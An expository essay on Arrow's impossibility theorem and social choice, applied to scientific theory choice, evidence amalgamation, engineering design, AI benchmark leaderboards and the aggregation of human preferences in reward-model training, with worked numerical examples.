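The 17 cycles are weak evidence by themselves, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. If all the students had tossed coins, we would expect about 15 or 16 cycles. But coin tosses would give cycles in both directions, and all 17 went in the direction that a majority of the criteria favoured. May concluded that we should ask under what conditions transitivity fails, not whether people's preferences are transitive.

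### When the theorem applies

Anyone who has to combine criteria can check whether Arrow's theorem is a problem by asking:

1. Could each criterion rank the options in any order? If not, the rule doesn't need an unrestricted domain.
2. Do the criteria provide more than rankings, on scales that we can compare? If so, the rule can use the extra information.
3. Must the rule compare each pair of options without considering the others? If not, it can give up independence and use, say, average ranks.

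If the answers are yes, no and yes, the theorem applies, and any rule that always gives a ranking and respects unanimity must let one criterion dictate. A dictating criterion is less offensive than a human dictator, because nobody owes criteria equal treatment, but it is still usually a bad way to choose. If safety dictated the choice of a car, the buyer would have to pay any price for the slightest improvement in safety.

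### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers have argued about these questions most in the case of scientific theories. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, named five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists could accept all five, weight them differently and rationally choose different theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories and scientists have only rankings to work with, there is no acceptable way to combine the criteria, whereas Kuhn thought there were many.

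Okasha objects to letting accuracy dictate the choice of theory and using simplicity only to break ties, as an empiricist might be happy to do. He argues that real data contain errors, and that a theory with enough adjustable parameters can match every error. It will then predict new data worse than a simpler theory would.

Okasha's preferred way out is to use more than rankings, as Amartya Sen did for people. Bayesian statistics does this with two criteria. A theory's prior probability measures how plausible it was before the evidence came in, and its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Bayesians rank theories by the product of the two:

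| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| T2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

T2 has the higher product. If T1's likelihood were 0.3, its product would be 0.18 and it would rank above T2, although T1 would still have the higher prior and T2 the higher likelihood. A rule that used only the two rankings would have to give the same result in both cases. Ranking theories by the product satisfies weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, and the comparison of any two theories depends only on their own priors and likelihoods.

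Few of Kuhn's criteria come with numbers like these. Okasha accepts that we may be able to rank theories by fruitfulness without being able to say how much more fruitful one is than another, and that rankings may be all we have for the great scientific revolutions. Stegenga (2015) concluded that richer information cannot rescue theory choice. In his reply, *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agreed that such information is often unavailable but rejected Stegenga's claim that the criteria must share a scale. Each criterion only needs its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, as length and weight have. We can then compare percentage gains and losses, or multiply the scores together. Changing the units of one criterion multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

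*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem 2026) considers criteria that grade theories instead of ranking them. As with voters' grades, grading helps only if "good" for simplicity is comparable with "good" for accuracy.

### Criteria with only one possible ranking

Okasha had originally thought it reasonable to require an unrestricted domain. Morreau (2013) disagreed in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. A voter can come to prefer a different candidate, but if one statistical model has two adjustable numbers and another has three, no discovery could make the second model simpler. The ranking of models by accuracy can vary more, because the data might have been different, but the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best straight line, since a straight line is a parabola with one number set to zero.

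Morreau illustrated how much this matters with an invented science that has seven theories and two criteria. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles, but the possible data in his example can produce at most 511 of them.

Susan Hurley had made a similar argument about moral reasons in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a moral value, unlike a person, cannot "change its mind" about given alternatives. If kindness favours visiting a sick friend over going to the cinema, a rule for weighing moral reasons needn't cover a case in which kindness favours the cinema.

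Okasha accepted Morreau's criticism but pointed out that Arrow's other conditions can also clash on many restricted domains. He didn't know whether they clash when simplicity allows only one ranking of the theories and accuracy allows any. John Weymark found that they don't clash if there are two criteria and neither produces ties.

Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories in the order T1, T2, T3. One rule that works in this case puts T3 last and orders T1 and T2 by accuracy. It always gives a ranking, and T3's accuracy never affects the comparison of T1 with T2. Putting T3 last can't violate weak Pareto, because T3 is always the least simple. Neither criterion is a dictator, since the rule puts T3 last even when T3 is the most accurate, and ranks T2 above the simpler T1 when T2 is more accurate.

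This is a poor way to balance simplicity against accuracy, because a single criterion settles each comparison. Weymark showed that the problem is partly unavoidable, since any set of three theories contains at least one pair that a single criterion decides.

### Impossibility within a single profile

If every criterion had only one possible ranking, there would be only one profile, and independence would have no effect because it links the results for different profiles. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile by replacing independence with a condition called neutrality. Neutrality requires that if every criterion ranks x against y exactly as it ranks z against w, the overall ranking must also order both pairs the same way.

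Two criteria and three theories are enough to show how this works:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Accuracy | T2 | T3 | T1 |

1. T1 is simpler than T2 but less accurate. It is also simpler than T3 but less accurate. By neutrality, T1 must therefore beat both, lose to both or tie with both.
2. T2 is better than T3 on both criteria, so it must rank above T3 overall (weak Pareto).
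3. If T1 tied with both, T2 and T3 would have to tie with each other, which contradicts step 2.
4. So T1 either beats both or loses to both. If it beats both, simplicity has settled every disagreement, and if it loses to both, accuracy has.

No criterion had to change its ranking at any point, so the objection to an unrestricted domain doesn't help here.

With more criteria, the argument needs a greater variety of theories. Morreau proved a version for domains that are "rich", meaning that for every way the criteria could rank three things, some profile has three theories ranked that way. If the number of criteria is finite, any rule for such a domain that meets neutrality and weak Pareto has a dictator. He then built a rich domain from 12 invented theories and 52 possible sets of data, but left open whether real science has this much variety.

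Neutrality is open to dispute. Morreau sees no reason why simplicity should matter as much in ecology as in physics, although he thinks scientists should treat similar choices within one field alike. Neutrality also prevents a rule from depending on the size of a difference. In the example, T1 might be almost as accurate as T3 and far less accurate than T2. Ranking them T2, T1, T3 would then be natural, but neutrality rules this out.

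### Combining evidence

Doctors deciding between hypotheses about a drug may have laboratory experiments, animal studies and clinical trials that support different hypotheses. In 2013 Jacob Stegenga argued that Arrow's theorem limits how we can combine such sources if each provides only a ranking of the hypotheses.

In *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice*, Cresto and Tajer (2020) replied that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. A surprising result may mean that either the hypothesis or one of the assumptions behind the experiment is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem and usually regard it as an obstacle to learning from experiments. But Cresto and Tajer argue that it makes combining evidence possible, because it restricts the profiles that a reasonable rule has to handle.

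Aki Lehtinen objected to using only rankings in the first place. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, gives an example in which three sources score the hypotheses x, y and z:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Source 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Total with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

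The rankings form a majority cycle, but if the sources are equally reliable, y has by far the strongest support. If Source 3 is far more reliable than the other two, z does. Ignoring a known difference in reliability between sources would be a mistake, even though giving some people's votes ten times the weight of others' would be unfair in an election.

Lehtinen also argues that anyone combining evidence must know something about how the sources compare, because deciding which evidence to include already gives some sources a positive weight and the rest a weight of zero. This doesn't settle whether a clinical trial should count twice or ten times as much as an animal study, and Lehtinen agrees that no algorithm can. Scientists can look at the evidence again before deciding how to combine it, but a regulator who has to publish a method before the trials begin can't.

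### What weights assume

Engineers have had the same argument about designs that must meet several criteria, such as being both light and strong. Maarten Franssen held that Arrow's theorem applies to any decision with several criteria. Scott and Antonsson's *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) argues that the theorem applies to engineering design only indirectly, because combining criteria is fundamentally different from combining people's preferences. Each side is right about some projects. A client who can say how much extra weight is acceptable for a given gain in strength has provided information that Arrow's framework leaves out. If three clients disagree about this, the engineers still have to combine people's preferences.

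A weighted sum turns such trade-offs into a rule. It multiplies each option's score on each criterion by a weight, and the option with the highest total wins. Like total utility, this always gives a ranking and meets the restated independence condition. The weights set the exchange rates between criteria. If a bridge gets 1 point for each year it lasts and loses 2 points for each million pounds it costs, the designer is willing to pay half a million pounds for an extra year. Stating the cost in thousands of pounds would change its weight from 2 to 0.002, so a weight means nothing without its units.

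Sometimes the purpose of the choice determines the exchange rate between criteria. The Akaike Information Criterion, a formula for choosing between statistical models, takes the logarithm of a model's likelihood and subtracts 1 for each adjustable number. That rate comes from a calculation of how well the models can be expected to predict new data, not from anyone's taste for simplicity.

A weighted sum also assumes that the exchange rate between criteria stays the same however well or badly an option does. Suppose three designs score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two criteria. No weights make the third design win, because if the weights add up to 1, it always gets 4 points while one of the others gets at least 5. Someone who needs a design that is tolerable on both criteria should set a minimum score for each, or compare the designs by their worst score.

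### Ranking AI models over several benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. A leaderboard that covers several benchmarks has to combine their results, and one way to do this is to average each model's ranks. This is the Borda count with benchmarks as voters, so a new model can reverse the order of two others. Here are invented scores, in per cent, for three models:

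| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 78 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 71 | 70 | 60 |
| Science | 66 | 64 | 55 |
| Translation | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Long documents | 40 | 58 | 50 |
| Average rank before Z arrives | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| Average rank after Z arrives | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Average score | 61.4 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

Before Z is added, X is ahead because it wins on three of the five benchmarks. Z then ranks between Y and X on translation and long documents, so X drops a place on each. On coding, Z ranks first, so X and Y each drop one place. Y therefore overtakes X, although neither model has changed and Z comes last overall.

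Morreau's objection does little to protect a leaderboard from impossibility results. The scores of existing models may be fixed, but the leaderboard also has to rank models that nobody has built yet, which could come in almost any order. A leaderboard satisfies neutrality if it treats all models alike and compares each pair using only how the benchmarks rank those two. If the models are varied enough, either one benchmark is then a dictator or the leaderboard sometimes fails to produce a ranking.

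Average scores avoid this. Y is ahead of X by 4.6 points whether or not Z is on the list. But averaging gives a point the same weight on every benchmark. X leads by 5 points in total on the first three benchmarks, and Y leads by 28 on the other two, so X would come first if points on the first three counted six times as much. There can be good reasons for unequal weights. A one-point gain halves a model's errors at 98 per cent but barely reduces them at 50. Including two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill also gives that skill double weight, even if the designer didn't intend it.

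Rescaling each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 would make the result depend on which models are listed, as it does when people's utilities are rescaled this way. A designer could instead set 0 at the score of random guessing and 1 at the score of a human expert.

### Training on several objectives

Developers also combine criteria when they train a model. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and if the developers have several aims, the loss has to combine them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

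One example is a neural network that learns to run auctions. Its designers want high revenue, and they want bidders to have no reason to lie about what an item is worth to them. They measure the incentive to lie by "regret", the most that a bidder could gain by lying. A common method is to maximise revenue minus a penalty for regret. Suppose one auction earns $100 with a regret of $4, and another earns $94 with a regret of $2. The second scores higher if the penalty is more than $3 per dollar of regret. Both criteria are in dollars, so the weight on regret has a clear meaning, but the designers still have to choose it. Some set a budget for regret instead, which makes the trade-off easier to control.

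The weight is useful only if the regret estimates are accurate. The training program makes these estimates by searching for lies that would benefit a bidder. An and Du report that a weak search can miss the best lies, so an auction may seem to reward honesty during training and then fail when bidders search harder. Increasing the penalty doesn't solve this, because it applies only to the regret that the search finds. More thorough searches give more reliable estimates, but they need much more computing power and can still miss kinds of lies they weren't designed to find.

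## How AI training already combines many people's preferences

Developers also combine preferences when they use human feedback to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

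The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable raters may disagree. The scores are therefore not necessarily estimates of a correct answer. Each response still gets a single score, so fitting the reward model settles the raters' disagreements, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under ideal conditions the standard method orders responses by Borda count.

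### Why the standard fit gives the Borda order

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, the chance that a rater prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

chance of choosing y over z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

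Now let A, B and C be three responses to one prompt, and let the 100 people be the raters. Suppose we know exactly what share of them prefers each response to each of the others, every pair counts equally, and a response can have any score at all. A response's win rate is its average share of the votes in its pairwise contests. This is its Borda score divided by 200, or 52.5 per cent for A, 55 for B and 42.5 for C. The proof has three steps:

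1. At the best fit, a slight change to one response's score can't improve the fit. By calculus, this means that the win rate the formula predicts for that response equals its actual win rate.
2. If x has a higher score than y, it also has a higher predicted win rate. The formula gives x a better chance than y against any third response, and a better than even chance against y itself.
3. Since predicted and actual win rates are equal, the response with the higher score also has the higher actual win rate, and so the higher Borda score.

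Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 1 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. For the 100 people, the fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C, so B comes first. The scores don't describe the group very well, though:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

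All three predictions are about 17 points too low because scores can't reproduce a cycle. The errors have to cancel out for each response, so the prediction for A is about 17 points too low against B and about 17 points too high against C.

The final stage of training can turn B's small lead into a large one. In theory, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. A weaker penalty for drifting means a larger β. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B's probability rises to 38 per cent when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 10, and 97 per cent when β is 50.

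Like the Borda count, the standard fit favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It can also give too little weight to strong needs. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, but the fitted scores don't reflect this enough.

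### Majority labels and Arrow's conditions

Many developers record only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the scores. A 65 to 35 preference then counts as 100 to 0, and the scores rank responses by their number of head-to-head wins, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. A, B and C win one contest each, so the reward model gives them equal scores, and training on those scores doesn't push the language model toward any one of them over the others.

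When each response's score can be set freely, the standard fit, like the Borda count, meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, its best-fitting score would be infinite, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite without changing the order. The Copeland rule also always gives a ranking and has no dictator. It meets weak Pareto because if everyone prefers x to y, x beats y and every response that y beats. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate independence too.

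The Copeland tie also breaks when 35 people move C from second place to last, the same change that let A overtake B under the Borda count. A now beats C as well as B, so it ranks above B, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

### Near-duplicate responses

In AI training, third options cause problems mainly through the choice of which responses to compare. A language model usually writes those responses, and it may give the same answer many times in slightly different words.

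Suppose it adds B2, a paraphrase of B. People feel the same about B and B2 when comparing either with A or C, and they split evenly between the two. The win rates change as follows:

| Response | Without B2 | With B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| B | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| B2 | | 53.3% |
| C | 42.5% | 36.7% |

A now comes first because it beats both B and B's copy, while B only ties with its copy. The Borda count has the same problem with clones.

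Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In one example, a response at the corner of a square has 37.5 per cent of the weight. After they add a near-copy, the original has 2.5 per cent and the copy has 39.5 per cent, for a total of 42 per cent, only slightly more than before. In our example, giving B and B2 each half the weight of a full response puts B back ahead of A.

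The weighted fit is provably robust if the data give the true preference shares for every pair and people's preferences change smoothly across the space. To test it in a less ideal setting, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score, but after near-duplicates were added, those focused on art did. The weighted scores hardly changed. They built this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

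The repair also depends on which measure of similarity developers choose. Two answers might share almost all their words but give opposite advice. They share one response's weight if the measure places them close together, and each gets its own if it places them far apart. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to find duplicates but do have to decide which responses count as close.

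### How a unanimous preference can lose

So far, each response's score could vary independently of the others. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features, which are numbers that describe a response. Because the scores now depend on the same features, some rankings may be impossible. For example, if a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 for three responses, a linear function of that feature can produce only two of the six possible strict rankings.

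Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model with linear scores can contradict a preference that every rater shares. Here is a version of their example. Sixty raters prefer whichever response has the higher total of two features, and 40 prefer whichever has less of the first. With complete data, the best linear fit is:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Score |
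|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 60 rank X over Y over Z, and the 40 rank them in reverse order. The fitted weights are 0.27 points per unit of the first feature and zero for the second.

We can now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of X and Y have 0.01 less of the first feature. Z's copy has −0.01 of the first feature and 0.02 of the second. All 100 raters prefer it to Z, the 60 because its total is higher and the 40 because it has less of the first feature. But adding the copies barely changes the fit, which still rewards mainly the first feature, so Z's copy scores lower than Z.

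A linear function that adds the two features would have avoided this, because it agrees with the 60 on every pair, and therefore with every majority and every unanimous preference. The fit doesn't produce this function because it also depends on the size of each majority. Z and its copy are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the error, while correcting the mistake would worsen predictions for the larger, disputed differences.

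The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and many other loss functions. Majority labels don't solve the problem either, because Ge and colleagues also proved that if scores must be linear, no rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise vote can always respect unanimity. Some developers fit a linear function to fixed features from a language model, but others train the features too, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

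### More flexible models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the score is a more flexible function, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable limits. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks, including the kind behind today's language models.

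These failures can matter even though large groups of raters seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as the voters, for example that a response should be helpful, honest and harmless. With only a few principles, one response will often be better than another on all of them, and the reward model might still give the better response a lower score.

Suitable data can prevent this failure of unanimity. Each comparison has a direction and a length, which come from the difference between the two responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a linear fit respects unanimity even on comparisons outside the data, provided that at least two voters want different things. If the lengths vary with direction, unanimity can fail again. Developers can rescale the lengths easily, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting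 the data or collecting more.

Even with this ideal data, the fit can contradict a majority ranking that a linear function could have matched. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the fit should always match the majority, because when two groups want different things, the result would switch completely from one group's wishes to the other's as soon as the balance passed 50 per cent.

### Building the conditions into the fit

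Another approach constrains the scores to agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, do this for linear reward models. Since a linear function may be unable to meet all the constraints, they let each response's score differ from the linear one and minimise the total size of the differences. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough majority constraints to break it, but never a unanimous one.

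This always has a solution, whatever the raters prefer, and if one response beats all the others head to head, that response ranks first. Arrow's theorem still applies to the adjusted scores, so they must violate independence. In the worst case, the total adjustment grows with the square of the number of responses.

The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a developer has to score new responses with the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Each group of five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic, and each test combined 500 of these sets of rankings. The linear scores contradicted the following shares of the preferences:

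| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Fit with constraints and penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These figures are for the comparisons used in the fitting. They show that much better linear scores existed for this data, but those scores might not work as well on new responses.

### How finely to distinguish responses

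A reward model's features also determine which responses can have different scores. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a perfect model would. They prove that this shortfall is always the sum of embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can match.

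We can calculate both parts for the 100 people, averaged over the three pairs:

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses look the same | 0.0655 | 0 | 0.0655 |
| A and B look the same | 0.0580 | 0 | 0.0580 |
| All three look different | 0 | 0.0577 | 0.0577 |

Distinguishing A from B removes the embedding loss but exposes the cycle that treating them as the same had hidden, and the total barely improves.

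Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total that has two parts. One part falls as the features become finer, and the other depends on how often cycles appear. Their theorem assumes that the scores never imply stronger preferences than the group has. They prove a similar bound for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

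Embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the features became finer in experiments on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But finer features alone can't raise the lowest achievable total, because a reward model can still give two responses the same score even when it can distinguish them. Any rise in the total must come from something else, such as limits on the scores or an imperfect fit.

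Developers usually train the features and the scores together, but this may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which each round of training makes high-scoring responses more common in the data. They found that neither embedding loss nor the frequency of cycles is certain to fall from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only when every response left in the data has the same score. In a test on artificial data, the total shortfall grew over ten rounds.

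## Which routes an AI serving many users could take

A developer doesn't always need to score each response the same way for every user. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, an AI system can give each user the length they prefer. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply in that case, because nobody has to combine the users' preferences.

### Where users can have their own answers

Few users make enough comparisons to train a model of their own. Some methods therefore assume that everyone's preferences are a mix of the same few components, and estimate each user's mix from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

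Developers can also train several reward models for different parts of the population. For the 100 people, three reward models with weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent would reproduce all three majorities, which no single set of scores can do. The system could then show several answers, let users choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random.

Some decisions still need a common rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) points out that one set of behaviours will probably never suit everyone, but that a model's defaults are powerful. Someone also has to decide how far users may change those defaults, especially when other people bear the consequences, as when a user asks for thousands of targeted political messages meant to manipulate the people who receive them.

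### How many dimensions do people disagree on?

If people's views on AI behaviour lay along one line, say from cautious to permissive, pairwise majority voting would avoid cycles. A developer can test this by asking people to rank several responses and checking whether one line fits the rankings.

There is little evidence that it would. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used 15 features to describe the preferences of 2,387 raters of chatbot responses. They chose 15 for ease of explanation and don't claim that it is enough. Even if 15 features were enough, weighted sums of them can produce every possible ranking of up to 16 responses, unless the responses' features are related in some special way, so many cycles would still be possible.

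A restricted domain is more plausible for a narrow question, such as how long answers should be by default. The developer can then set the default to the median of people's favourite lengths.

### What one comparison leaves out

Suppose a developer wants the response with the highest total utility. Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, and raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula now needs a number, which Halpern and colleagues call η (eta), for how sharply choices depend on the gap in utility between two responses. If η is 5, a rater picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, and 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.1.

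| Number of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 80 | 0 | About 0.1 | 38% |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50% |

X gives people 2.5 times as much utility as Y, but the vote is a tie. If we swapped X and Y in the table, the vote would still be a tie, but Y would be the better response. With only one comparison per rater, we can't tell these two populations apart, however many raters there are. This is because the chance that a rater picks the response they prefer levels off near 100 per cent. A utility gap ten times as wide moves that chance only four times as far from 50 per cent, so 80 people with weak preferences can cancel out 20 with strong ones.

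A second comparison from the same rater helps distinguish people who don't care from people who do. People who don't care will give the same answer to two very similar questions about half the time if they answer each independently, while people with a gap of 1 will do so almost 99 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of preference exist and how common each is.

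Asking raters for the best of three responses can also reveal differences that pairwise votes can't. In Sprumont's example, one group is split between the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, and another is split between 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Pairwise votes couldn't distinguish the two groups, but when raters pick the best of three, the first group divides between 1 and 3, and the second between 1 and 2. Response times may add information too, since they can indicate how strongly a rater feels.

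With this information, a developer could pursue goals other than the highest total utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first response.

Developers can get much of this information by tracking which answers came from the same rater. Treating everyone's scale from 0 to 1 as equally important is harder to justify. In a follow-up to its public survey, OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with larger numbers showing that they cared more. Adding up such ratings gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale freely. A developer can check for this by rescaling each person's ratings and seeing whether the result changes.

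### Training a model to play against itself

Nash learning from human feedback compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then plays a game against an opponent that answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the predicted share of people who prefer its answer. Developers aim to find the mixture of answers that does best against the strongest possible opponent.

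If A, B and C were the only possible responses, this would be the game that defines a maximal lottery, so the model should learn to give A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 and C 30. With open-ended text, nobody can list every response and solve the game directly, so the model is trained against versions of itself. If it gives A too often, it loses to opponents that give C. Training then makes C more common, which gives B an advantage, and so on. At the equilibrium, no opponent has an advantage.

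Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared this method with standard training by a measure called distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. The worst case depends on η through this expression:

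D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning's distortion never exceeds D. Standard training ranks responses by Borda count, and its distortion never exceeds D² if it can move all the way to the top response.

| η | Chance of picking the better response when the gap is 1 | Limit for Nash learning (D) | Limit for standard training (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
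| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The last column is a guarantee and may be too pessimistic. Gölz and colleagues proved only that, for large η, the worst case for standard training is at least about η, which is twice the limit for Nash learning. They also proved that with many possible responses and one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee less than D. Collecting more comparisons from each rater doesn't improve the guarantee for standard training or Nash learning, because neither uses information about which answers came from the same person.

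Standard training can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Suppose η is 5, and 97 raters give X a utility of 0.2, Y 0 and Z 1, while the other three give Y 1 and both X and Z 0. The average utility is 0.194 for X and 0.03 for Y. But Y wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with Z, and X wins only 3.2 per cent, so if nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X. Now suppose the original model almost never writes Z, and training can't change that much. The trained model's outputs are then mainly limited to X and Y, and training favours Y, whose average utility is less than a sixth of X's.

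Nash learning avoids this mistake because its opponent must also stay close to the original model. The contest is then mainly between X and Y, and raters choose X 71 per cent of the time. The limit D still holds. For standard training, the worst case grows exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the developer doesn't choose the two responses in each pair independently.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, also fits Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues note that its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much utility a typical leaderboard or training run loses.

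Nash learning has other weaknesses. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the other responses' chances of being chosen, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is. A bare majority can also decide the outcome entirely. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues propose a method that guarantees each response a chance of being chosen that is at least some fraction of its share of first-place rankings.

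Pairwise votes limit what those shares can be. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to both B and C, so A can't have more first places than its lowest pairwise vote. For the 100 people, these limits are 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. They add up to exactly 100, so each limit must equal the true number of first places. Usually the limits add up to more, and the method has to work with a range of possible shares.

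### Who writes the menu

The arguments for relaxing independence when the menu is fixed rarely apply to a language model, because it can always write another response. The responses that raters compare usually come from a model too, so the developer who chooses the model and selects its answers controls the menu. No aggregation rule can choose a compromise that the model never generates.

For each prompt in its survey, OpenAI generated three responses meant to represent different realistic opinions and added one from its GPT-4o model. It acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. A developer can test how much the choice of candidate responses affects the result by getting candidates from another model or from the raters and checking whether a different response wins.

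A fixed menu is more realistic when the options are written policies. If a company publishes four possible rules on political content and asks people to choose one, it can close the list before the vote.

### Setting a limit on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model by its impact, meaning how much more or less of each feature people get from the model's choices than from coin tosses. Suppose a model's impact is 0.3 more detail and 0.1 less caution. Someone who values a unit of detail at 2 and a unit of caution at 5 gains 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.1, while someone who values caution the same but detail at 1 loses 0.2.

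Because these sums are linear, a developer can look for the model with the highest total welfare that keeps everyone at or above a chosen floor. This is the same as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of the 2,387 raters. Maximising total welfare, standard training and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors limited these losses, but higher floors lowered average welfare. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people, so a strict floor gives those people something close to a veto.

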